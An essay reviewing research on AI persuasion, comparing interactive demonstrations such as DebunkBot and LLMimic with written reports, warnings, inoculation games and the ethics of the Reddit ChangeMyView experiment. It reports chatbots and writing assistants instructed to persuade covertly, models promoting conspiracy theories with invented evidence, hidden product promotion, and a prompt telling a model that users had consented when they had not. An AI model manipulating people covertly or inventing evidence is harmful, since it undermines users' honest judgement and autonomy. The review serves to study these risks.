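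Costello and colleagues found no such drop when they warned people who believed conspiracy theories, and DebunkBot's purpose is clear from its name. For a policy demonstration, a reasonable compromise would be to tell visitors at the start that the chatbot might argue for a position, and to reveal its instructions after the second rating. Even this warning might reduce the effect, and nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

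The debriefing would show the visitor the chatbot's exact instruction, explain that the software had picked the side at random, and present the best arguments for the other side. It should also correct any false claims the chatbot made. This is hard to do within seconds, so a careful maker would tell the chatbot to use only accurate arguments and would choose policies whose main facts the maker could check in advance. The visitor could then decide whether to let the maker keep the conversation.

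### Outdated impressions

CivAI's founders believe that people judge AI by weak systems they once tried. Hiregowdara told Pluribus News that he hoped lawmakers would base their decisions on the current technology rather than "some outdated impression of it". In Speech Technology's *CivAI Launches AI Voice Game to Demonstrate the Future of AI*, Hansen says that people can easily miss how important AI is because "ChatGPT can be very stupid". He says that a conversation with an emotional, argumentative character can help them recognize its importance.

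The trials partly support this. The 2025 version of GPT-4o was clearly more persuasive than the 2024 version, so someone who last argued with a chatbot in 2024 may well underestimate newer ones. CivAI makes the broader claim that "just about everyone" underestimates AI, but it cites no survey. Some people probably overestimate AI, especially its influence on elections, where the visible effects have so far been small.

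The argument also assumes that a vivid demonstration will correct people's impressions without pushing them too far the other way. In the 2025 experiments, which used text conversations, the most effective strategy was to give information. But CivAI designed the game's characters to seem as if they had emotions and goals, so a player could easily conclude that a crying, pleading chatbot is more persuasive than one that lists facts.

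### The third-person effect

People may accept that AI can persuade but assume that it persuades only other people. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, the tendency to think that the media influence others more than oneself. CivAI made a related claim about AI companions to The Atlantic in March 2026, saying that it is easy to get drawn into a social conversation with an AI and that "many people that feel they aren't susceptible to this are wrong" (quoted in CivAI's *Press*).

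Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?*, investigated where the gap comes from. In three studies, they compared people's own and others' attitudes before and after persuasion with people's later estimates of those attitudes. People underestimated how much their own attitudes had changed, or would have changed, but did not overestimate how much others' attitudes had.

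This is a good argument for demonstrations that persuade the visitor, provided that the software saves the first rating. A person who moved from 30 to 42 might remember starting at 38. Seeing the original 30 on screen would contradict that memory, but reading about an average shift would not. The argument is much weaker for the other three forms, which include most of CivAI's demonstrations. Someone who watches a presenter fool a colleague, or who generates a fake tweet about Philadelphia, can still think that only other people would fall for it.

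The third-person effect is well documented for mass media, according to *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses* by Moser, Paul and colleagues. But researchers have also suggested that it reverses for messages people approve of, such as public service announcements. People may be happy to say that a good cause moved them. If so, DebunkBot is a poor way to challenge people's belief that they are immune to persuasion, because giving up a conspiracy theory is flattering. A demonstration on an ordinary political question would be a harder and more useful test.

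It is also unclear how far people feel immune to AI. Fu and Li (2026), in *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, analysed 726 questionnaires about AI-generated misinformation and found that people recognised that it could easily influence them too. The survey measured people's beliefs about their vulnerability, not actual influence, and it covered misinformation in general rather than conversations with chatbots. Still, if many people already consider themselves vulnerable, they have less to learn from a demonstration. Respondents who saw larger effects on themselves and others were also more inclined to take corrective action against misinformation, but not restrictive action. This offers little support for organisations that hope a sense of vulnerability will lead people to support new rules.

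### Seeing for oneself

Readers of a report have to trust its authors, at least until someone checks the data. CivAI argues that its demonstrations require less trust, and calls the evidence they provide "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand".

Firsthand experience can prove some claims. One example is enough to show that AI can write a false report about a polling place, and a user who chooses the city knows that CivAI didn't write the tweet in advance. But the user still has to take a lot on trust. CivAI picked the model, the instructions and the false stories, and the user can't check its cost estimate from the tweet. Similarly, a visitor persuaded by a chatbot can't tell whether its maker chose an easy topic. Firsthand experience helps less the more a demonstration's message depends on the result being typical.

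The maker's goals also matter. Pluribus News reported that CivAI's founders don't pitch specific policies to lawmakers, but CivAI has since called for an independent regulator and argued in the Wall Street Journal for policies on powerful open models. The Center for AI Policy openly hoped that its exhibition would motivate Congress to pass legislation. Audiences therefore have as much reason to ask how the examples were chosen as they would with an advocacy group's report, though these goals don't make a demonstration misleading.

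### Holding attention

Hansen describes the voice game as an attempt to overcome people's indifference to AI. Lawmakers have many reports to read besides those about AI, and a fake recording of their own voice is harder to ignore. "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you," Moore told Pluribus News. He said that after the demonstrations in Arizona, many more people said they understood the problem.

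DebunkBot shows that an interactive tool can attract a large audience, which few academic papers do. Costello expected The New York Times to write about the study, but its article featured the website prominently, and many readers went to try it. About 65,000 people had used it by the time of his interview with American University, and more than 100,000 had visited by 2025, according to Pioneers of AI's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?*

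Much of this attention was brief. Dollman found that the vast majority of the site's early visitors left without finishing the conversation. Those who finished were an unusual group. More of them had doctorates than had ended their education with high school, and 68% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Attention is useful only if people learn something from it, and comments such as Moore's can't show that they did without a comparison with people who read the same information.

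### Keeping up with new models

Research on persuasion takes so long that the models are often out of date when the results appear. The meta-analysis published in December 2025, for example, relied partly on GPT-3 models. The operators of a demonstration website can switch models in an afternoon. Costello and his colleagues ran their study with GPT-4 Turbo. The public DebunkBot now uses Google's Gemini, according to Bittel's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. CivAI has also revised its briefings as AI has changed, for example by adding a demonstration about biological attacks.

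Switching to a current model makes a demonstration a better guide to what people will meet elsewhere, but the published evidence was gathered with the old model. In the original study, a professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. That is an excellent result for GPT-4 Turbo, but it doesn't show how accurate Gemini is. Bittel writes that the new model makes DebunkBot better equipped than ever, which is plausible, but mentions no trial that tested it.

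### The case for written reports

A report's main advantage is that it can give an average and show how much people differ. Dollman found that 61% of DebunkBot's visitors became less confident in their conspiracy theory, 23% didn't change and 17% became more confident. A visitor who knew only their own result could have drawn the wrong lesson from it. If their confidence rose, they might decide that AI can't persuade people, and if it dropped from 100 to 0, they might decide that no one can resist it.

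Reports also state how uncertain the average is and what the researchers compared it with. The conspiracy study had a control group that talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, but the public site has no control group.

A report can include results that are hard to demonstrate. Kalla's covert chatbot argued with people for eight weeks and barely changed their views. Nobody could show that to a committee in ten minutes, and an audience that saw the chatbot have no effect would probably think the software had failed. An organisation that relies on demonstrations will therefore tend to show effects that appear immediately, and its audience may never hear about those that faded or never appeared.

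Finally, other people can check a written record. Costello told DW that he and his co-authors might have missed something, and he encouraged other groups to replicate their work. Those groups need to know the instructions, the questions and the model. The people behind the chatbot in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* keep its prompt private because they worry that someone could alter it to argue for falsehoods. This precaution is understandable, but it makes their chatbot hard to evaluate. When a critic on the forum complained that the chatbot had invented a statistic and linked to pages that didn't exist, the two sides could only argue over excerpts from his conversations.

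An organisation can use both formats. *Human-AI dialogue research* lists Rand, Pennycook and Costello's conspiracy paper together with the experimental materials, the participants' conversations and a link to the chatbot, DebunkBot. A visitor can argue with DebunkBot, then read what it wrote to the participants and see how much their beliefs changed on average.

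## Whether demonstrations inform or protect people better than text

No published trial seems to have compared a demonstration of AI persuasion with a written report on the same findings, so the evidence on whether demonstrations work better is indirect. The closest comparison is a trial of interactive tutorials about AI, which did not detect better understanding in people who used the tutorials than in people who read the same material as a PDF. In some other experiments, a few sentences of written warning roughly halved a chatbot's influence, but similar warnings have failed in others.

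### Four possible outcomes

A demonstration could change an audience in several ways, and a trial has to measure each one separately:

- **Knowledge** is what people understand, for example that chatbots persuade largely by making many factual claims.
- **Concern** is how serious a problem they think AI persuasion is, and whether they would support action against it.
- **Resistance** is how little a persuasive chatbot moves them afterwards.
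- **General distrust** is a lower opinion of everything AI writes, whether true or false.

People's alarm about AI persuasion, their understanding of how it works, and their ability to judge when to trust a chatbot can change independently. A legislator might leave a briefing alarmed but with no better idea of how AI persuades people. Someone who distrusts every chatbot will be hard for one to manipulate, but may also reject a correct answer about a medicine's side effects.

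### Interactive tutorials and a PDF

In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 605 American adults to three groups of about 200. One group used an interactive web tutorial from Google, in which they could, for example, change how a dataset was put together and watch the AI's classifications change. Another read a PDF with the same explanations but no simulations, and the third had no tutorial. Before and afterwards, the researchers tested participants' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about realistic cases, such as a recruitment tool that might disadvantage some applicants.

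After adjustment for first scores, the PDF readers scored 1 point out of 100 lower than the interactive group, and people with no tutorial scored 4 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The standard error was 3 points, so the PDF could have been anywhere from about 7 points worse than the interactive tutorial to 5 points better. This rules out a large advantage for interactivity, though a modest one is still possible.

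Zhao and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion, partly because the interactive group improved significantly on three of the four topics. But people often do better the second time they take a test. On datasets, the interactive group rose from 53% to 67%, while people who had seen no tutorial rose from 46% to 58%. On questions about topics they had not studied, the interactive group did significantly better than people with no tutorial, but not significantly better than the PDF readers.

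The researchers did not measure concern, resistance or whether the learning lasted. They also paid the PDF readers to finish, so the trial could not test one of the main arguments for demonstrations, which is that they hold the attention of people who would never read a report. The interactive version might do better in a trial that let people stop whenever they liked.

Other trials of interactive material have often lacked a text version for comparison. For example, *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) describes a test of an interactive guide to the uses of facial recognition, but the control group used a dashboard, which is also visual.

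### Playing the part of a language model

The best evidence that an interactive exercise can make people more resistant to AI persuasion comes from *Train Yourself as an LLM* by Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026). They built LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player first predicts the next word in a text, then answers questions by imitating sample answers, and finally picks which of two acceptable replies would earn the higher reward. An on-screen score changes with each choice. Some examples involve persuasion. For instance, the player writes persuasive messages about losing weight and learns how models use emotional appeals and personalisation.

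The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play LLMimic or watch an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each participant then met a GPT-4o chatbot that either asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without naming a particular cause, or helped them book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "Featured". Participants counted as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose the promoted hotel. They knew that no real money would change hands, but the researchers asked them to act as if it would.

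| Situation | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Request for money without a cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Hotel booking | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The overall gap of 11 percentage points was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) after Fan and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds. A simple comparison of the two percentages gives a 95% interval from about −1 to 23 points, which includes zero. The gap was not significant in any single situation. A small part of the gap arose because more LLMimic players than video watchers happened to get the request for money without a cause, which persuaded the fewest people. If both groups had faced the same mix of situations, the gap would have been about 9.5 points.

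The control group is a bigger problem than the statistics. The control group's video differed from LLMimic in subject as well as format, so the result cannot show that playing a role helped. A page of text explaining how models learn to persuade might have worked just as well. Fan and colleagues recommend a more closely matched control group for future work.

It is also unclear how LLMimic made people more resistant, if it did. The players rated their knowledge of AI higher than the video group did (55.2 against 51.4 out of 70), and the biggest difference was in how well they thought they could explain AI's training. They did not feel significantly better at noticing or preventing AI's influence on their decisions. Neither self-rated knowledge nor trust in AI predicted who was persuaded, and trust fell by a similar amount in both groups.

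The payments are weak evidence that players became more discerning instead of refusing everything. In the charity situation, players pledged an average of about $50 and video watchers about $47, counting those who gave nothing. When the chatbot gave no cause, players pledged about $11 and video watchers about $20. But only 11 people in each group agreed to pay in that situation, so a few individuals could have produced the difference. Fan and colleagues did not follow up with participants, and nobody knows how long any protection lasts.

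### A few sentences of warning

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a much simpler method on 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their views. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage.

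The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% on average (interval 37% to 60%), but this figure is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. Without the warning, opinions changed by an average of 8.4 points on a 0–100 scale. The warning reduced that by about 2 points, which is only about a quarter. The two results differ because Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic and type of argument before averaging, and opinions moved much further on some topics than others. The experiments had no neutral conversation for comparison, so the 8.4 points may include some ordinary variation in people's answers, but the comparison between warned and unwarned participants is still fair.

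The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, but a separate experiment supports it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that the disclosure of persuasive intent described earlier roughly halved the chatbot's effect. Participants who knew its purpose said they argued back more, whereas people usually seem to argue less with a machine than with another person. These participants also wrote slightly more messages.

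Nobody has tested LLMimic against a written warning, and the studies measured different things, so comparing their percentages can't show which works better. But a warning takes seconds to read, while LLMimic takes 15 minutes to play, and the evidence for warnings comes from far more people. An organisation that mainly wants to make people resistant to persuasion would need a good reason to choose the game.

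### Where warnings failed

Warnings had no detectable effect in a study of AI writing assistants by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 2,582 people wrote short essays on a public issue in two experiments. Some had an assistant that the researchers had told to favour one side. It suggested phrases of about 24 words, which participants could accept by pressing a key. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had found a similar influence on users' views, using essays about whether social media is good for society.

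In the first experiment, on standardised testing in schools, people who used the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions moved towards its position. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing without help, and their opinions moved less.

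This is some of the strongest evidence that an interactive format can influence people more than text with the same arguments. A hands-on demonstration may therefore change attitudes, including attitudes to AI, more than a report would. But a format that influences people more does not necessarily inform them better. The people in this experiment were not learning to judge the arguments better, and about three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

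The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Neither approach reduced the change in their opinions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was very surprised, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

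Warnings also did little in an online shop. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked people to choose an e-book and randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books without saying so, 61.2% of participants chose one. When the researchers told participants that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one. The drop was not statistically significant, and the interval for the change runs from a rise of about 1 point to a drop of 12. If participants had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book, so a warning that halved the chatbot's influence would have reduced the figure to about 41%, which is hard to reconcile with the data.

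### Why the results differ

One possible reason is that some warnings tell people more than others. The disclosure of intent made a difference, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI label did not, probably because at least 98% of participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Orchinik and Rand found that a general warning worked about as well as one that stated which side the chatbot would take, although the second experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

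The content of the warning might explain the writing-assistant result, but the two news reports describe it differently. Science News compares it to the familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, while Dolan says it explicitly warned that the tool was biased. If it resembled the familiar notice, participants may have learned little from it. However, a warning about error did make participants less likely to adopt an AI system's bias in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where they sorted tissue samples with help from a system that was consistently wrong about some of them.

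Another explanation is that people can resist an argument more easily when someone else is making it. A chatbot that argues for a policy is clearly a separate speaker, so a warned participant knows what to resist. A writing assistant suggests words for the participant's own essay. People may then adjust their opinions to match what they wrote, infer their opinions from it, or find one side's arguments easier to remember. Williams-Ceci mentions all three possibilities, but her team did not design its experiments to separate them. Nobody has given the same warning to users of a chatbot and users of a writing assistant in one trial.

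Timing is a less convincing explanation. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings need to appear alongside the biased suggestions, but in the book experiment the "Sponsored" labels stayed on screen throughout and made no significant difference.

The effect of a warning may also depend on the subject. People may not mind a shop promoting a novel to them but resent a hidden attempt to change their politics. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings might work differently for factual beliefs, and Costello and colleagues found that a warning made no detectable difference to people discussing a conspiracy theory. The studies differ in their participants, models and warnings, so the role of the subject remains untested.

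### Lessons from misinformation games and phishing exercises

Psychologists have studied a similar kind of training since at least 1961, when William McGuire proposed that people could build resistance to persuasion by first meeting a weakened version of an argument, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies this idea, called inoculation, to AI. It argues that people need to experience AI's failures, not just hear about them.

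The older evidence it cites supports inoculation better than it supports the idea that people need to experience persuasion themselves. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that inoculation worked in many settings and gave some protection even against arguments the training had not covered. In another project, people got better at identifying manipulative content just by watching short videos, at a cost of about five cents a view.

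Games make the training active. In Bad News, players learn manipulation techniques by spreading fake news to build an audience. In *Towards psychological herd immunity*, Basol and colleagues (2021) studied a shorter game about COVID-19 misinformation and a set of infographics. Both helped people spot manipulation, and the game's effects were somewhat larger. This modestly supports active training, although infographics are easier to distribute.

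The benefit can fade within weeks. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (Maertens et al., 2021) compared people who played Bad News with people who played Tetris. When the researchers tested participants regularly, the protection lasted at least three months. Without these tests, it was no longer significant after two months. The tests may have worked as reminders, which a one-off demonstration would not provide.

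Some of the apparent protection may also come from general suspicion. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed earlier trials and found that such games made players more likely to call any news item false, but no better at telling true news from false. In a study that showed players only false headlines, this suspicion would have looked like an improvement in spotting false news.

Simulated phishing is the closest workplace equivalent of a demonstration that targets its own audience. An employer sends staff a fake scam email, then shows a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation through ten fake campaigns over eight months. Trained employees clicked only slightly less often than untrained ones, and most people spent very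 little time on the lessons. Employees who finished an interactive lesson did better in later campaigns, but this may be because careful employees were more likely to finish it.

This result casts doubt on the idea that being fooled once teaches people to be careful. But it may not apply to briefings, because people set time aside for them, whereas phishing lessons interrupt the working day. Training people to recognise their own biases has also had mixed results outside the classroom, according to *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking*. The paper's more promising example is the simple habit of checking what other sources say about a website before trusting it.

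### Concern, resistance and distrust

Many demonstrations seem designed to raise concern, but none of these trials tested whether they raise it more than text does. Written information can have some effect. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who read the chatbot's instructions supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. But they had also just talked to the chatbot, which makes the combination similar to a demonstration with a good explanation. The result therefore doesn't show what the conversation or the text would do alone.

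The results on distrust are somewhat reassuring. Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. The estimated fall was 0.8 points out of 100, and the upper end of the interval was a fall of 2.4 points. Some loss of trust could be healthy. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review, argues that education should help people match their trust to what a system can do, and describes research in which people who knew more about AI trusted medical AI less because they understood its risks better.

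A question about trust in general doesn't measure whether people can tell which chatbots to trust. To find out, researchers would have to give some participants an honest chatbot and others a misleading one, then test whether a warning or demonstration reduced the misleading chatbot's influence more than the honest one's. None of the experiments on warnings or LLMimic did this. LLMimic players were less likely to give money to a fraudster, but also less likely to give to Save the Children. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving less to a charity may not count as protection.

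## What a single demonstration cannot show

Ratings can change for reasons other than persuasion, so a visitor whose rating rises by 12 points after arguing with a chatbot can't be sure the chatbot caused the change, though they will probably conclude that it did. People also differ so much that an average effect of 10 points is hard to see in any one person.

### One visitor's result

Suppose a persuasive conversation moves ratings an average of 10 points towards the AI's side, with a standard deviation of 20. After a neutral chat, the average change is zero, with the same standard deviation. Both sets of changes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). These numbers are invented, but the standard deviation is plausible. In the earlier worked example, ratings had a standard deviation of 28 and a correlation of 0.8 between first and final answers, which implies a standard deviation of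 about 18 for the changes.

| Change towards the AI's side | Visitors in 100, persuasive conversation | Visitors in 100, neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points or more | 60 | 40 |
| 12 points or more | 46 | 27 |
| 40 points or more | 7 | 2 |
| None, or away from the AI's side | 31 | 50 |

Suppose someone sees a visitor's 12-point rise without knowing which of the two kinds of chat the visitor had. If they thought both kinds equally likely beforehand, they should now be only 54% sure that the chat was the persuasive kind. Even a 40-point rise should make them only 71% sure.

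These figures depend on how much ratings fluctuate without any persuasion. People who answer the same question twice within ten minutes may be more consistent than assumed here. If the spread after a neutral chat were only 5 points, just 16 in 100 visitors would move 5 points or more after such a chat, and a 12-point rise would be much better evidence of persuasion. But measuring that spread requires a control group, which a single visitor doesn't have.

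With enough people, the individual fluctuations largely cancel out. The number needed in each group is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 10)² ≈ 63

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means the trial would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. The last term is the spread divided by the effect, so an effect of 5 points would need four times as many people, or about 250 per group. A committee of 20, split evenly between the two chats, would find a significant difference only about one time in five.

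### Two wrong lessons

A visitor whose rating doesn't move may decide that AI persuasion isn't a real risk. In the model, though, 31 people in 100 stay put or move the other way after a persuasive conversation, and the average effect is still 10 points. Feeling uninfluenced is also weak evidence. In the online bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, fewer than one participant in five noticed that the researchers had told the chatbots to promote particular products, Salvi says in Swissinfo's *Swiss shoppers trust chatbots. Should they?*

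A visitor whose opinion moves can mistakenly credit the AI with an ordinary fluctuation. Even after a neutral chat, 40 visitors in 100 would move at least 5 points in the direction the AI would have argued for. Politeness could increase that number if a presenter is watching.

Quoting a published average may not correct either mistake. If a trial had 2,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect would run from about 8.8 to 11.2 points. But the middle 95% of individuals would range from 29 points away from the AI's side to 49 points towards it. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) compared these two kinds of range in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*. People who saw confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it. Even experts confuse the precision of an average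 with the predictability of individual results, according to *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues).

### Objections to demonstrations

Presenters can choose examples that work. One participant's belief in chemtrails did rise from 49 to 99, but in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, only 7% of people moved 40 points or more towards their conspiracy theory. The researchers put all the conversations from that experiment online, so readers can see how unusual a case is. Presenters could likewise publish the result of every run, or let the audience draw the topic at random.

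The choice of model can matter even more. In a later experiment, the same team told four models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Belief rose by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 with Grok 4 and 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 14.0 points with GPT-5.2, because that model usually argued against the theory instead. Two presenters using the same script with different models could therefore leave their audiences with opposite impressions of AI. Presenters can reduce this problem by naming the model they used, and can reduce it further by running a second one.

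Another objection is that a demonstration may alarm people more than the field evidence justifies. Kalla's covert chatbot moved attitudes less than a tenth as far as one open conversation did. If the covert chatbot's effect were about 1 point, 42 visitors in 100 would move 5 points or more, compared with 40 after a neutral chat, and no live audience could see the difference. Defenders can reply that a demonstration shows what happens when somebody talks to a persuasive chatbot. That is fair if the presenter also explains how rarely campaigns get people into such conversations. Without that information, the demonstration encourages the audience to overestimate how often they happen.

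Demonstrations might also give propagandists ideas, though campaigns already use persuasive chatbots and the basic method is publicly known. Costello and colleagues found that ordinary GPT-4o followed instructions to promote a conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, the same rate as a version with almost all its safeguards removed. The concern is stronger when a demonstration reveals a specially trained model or a tested set of false claims. The maker can leave those out, since visitors don't need them to understand the risk.

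Finally, it seems odd to persuade people in order to warn them about persuasion. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), a paper on the ethics of using bots in experiments, argues that deception deliberately circumvents participants' autonomy, because researchers use it when they expect people to behave differently if they know the truth. The paper makes an exception for people who have consented to being deceived. A demonstration can get that consent, and if the software picks the chatbot's side at random, the maker isn't using it to win support for a policy. But an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation is still using the visitor's experience as an argument, and it should disclose this.

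### What the maker owes the visitor

Consent doesn't require the maker of a demonstration to explain everything in advance. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told participants in the consent form that they might talk to an AI model. For *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), the researchers left the study's aim out of the consent form but included nothing false. Afterwards they explained how they had biased the models and offered to delete participants' data, though nobody requested deletion. A demonstration could likewise withhold some details beforehand, but never lie about them.

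The maker could reveal the chatbot's assigned side and instructions gradually. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), the researchers interviewed participants and revealed the chatbot's hidden strategies in stages, so they could first record what people thought it was doing. A demonstration could ask visitors to guess the chatbot's instructions before revealing them, and ask for a third rating afterward. Salvi and colleagues similarly asked participants, before and after the debriefing, whether they would rather keep their chosen book or take cash.

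Correcting the chatbot's false claims can have a large effect. In the first conspiracy experiment, a corrective conversation reduced belief by 19.2 points from its level after the persuasion, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. This is strong evidence that correction works immediately, but the researchers did not report whether the effect lasted. The drop below the starting point was welcome only because about nine in ten of the theories were false. If a correction about the state pension age also pushed belief below its starting point, it would persuade the visitor of the other side. On policy questions, the maker should therefore correct the facts without trying to win the visitor over.

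Correcting individual claims may not be enough, because selective facts can mislead people too. Costello and colleagues found that belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations where ordinary GPT-4o's claims were most accurate, so the correction has to supply missing context as well. People who heard the case for a conspiracy theory also trusted AI more afterward. Because a visitor who quits halfway could leave misinformed and more trusting of AI, the software should show the debriefing to anyone who tries to exit early.

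A visitor's ratings and explanations reveal political opinions, and perhaps details about health or religion. The software can calculate the result and then delete these records unless the visitor separately agrees to let the maker keep them. Visitors should also know whether the conversation goes to an outside AI company. Legislators at a briefing each need a private screen, since they may not want colleagues to see their ratings change.

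### The Reddit experiment

The 2025 dispute over the Zurich experiment on Reddit shows what can happen when researchers neglect these duties. Over about four months, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments on ChangeMyView, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers measured success by counting "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view. They did not tell the users, the moderators or Reddit about the experiment.

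The researchers also used a second model to infer each user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt, which falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and that it didn't need to worry about ethics or privacy.

The researchers defended the secrecy in a statement quoted by Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They argued that the study would not have been feasible if they had disclosed the AI, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The first point has some merit, but the researchers had alternatives. A moderator said the forum was happy to help researchers who asked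 first. The moderators also noted that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on unwitting users.

The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, the committee originally approved arguments based on values, and the researchers never sought approval for personalised replies. The university considered the risks minimal but formally warned the principal investigator. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also said that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that the researchers were responsible. It was unclear which institution the people on the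 forum could hold to account.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University, asked whether users could still trust that they were arguing with people. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. They also permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The results would have been hard to interpret anyway because, according to Pursuit, the study had no controls for other bots, trolls or deleted posts.

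Secrecy is harder to justify in a demonstration than in this experiment, which was meant to test how people respond when they suspect nothing. Visitors to a demonstration come to find out what AI can do.

### Pairing one result with a trial

To avoid both wrong lessons, the result screen could show every participant's result from a controlled trial, not just the averages. It might have two rows of 100 dots, one row for people who had a persuasive conversation and one for people who had a neutral chat. Each dot's position would show how far that person's rating moved, and a marker would show the visitor's change.

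With the invented numbers, a visitor who moved 12 points would learn that 46 in 100 people moved at least that far after a persuasive conversation, compared with 27 in 100 after a neutral chat. A visitor who didn't move would see that not moving was common in both groups, although the persuasive row was centred 10 points further along. The screen could also show participants' results one at a time. Hofman and colleagues found that animations of possible outcomes reduced readers' errors more than changing the chart's scale did.

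The trial would have to use the same model, instructions, policies and rating questions as the demonstration, and its participants would need the same information beforehand. Visitors should also see results from people who started on the same side of the issue as they did, because opponents usually change their views more than supporters do.

None of the main published trials fits exactly. The 2025 experiments used models that are now old. Costello and colleagues had no neutral group. Hackenburg and colleagues had a neutral group in their contest with expert humans, but did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

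The maker would therefore probably have to run a new trial. With 63 people per group, the trial could detect the average effect, but the estimated share who moved 5 points or more would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. With 500 per group, the uncertainty would fall to about 4 points. If the website were popular, the maker could collect the data there by randomly giving some visitors a neutral chat first and offering them the persuasive one afterwards. Those results would describe the site's visitors, not the public, and the maker would have to collect new data whenever the model changed.

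Neither row of dots would show how long the changes last or how often such conversations happen outside a demonstration. The screen should also show how much of the effect remained months later in the longest follow-up, and how little effect Kalla's covert chatbot had in eight weeks.
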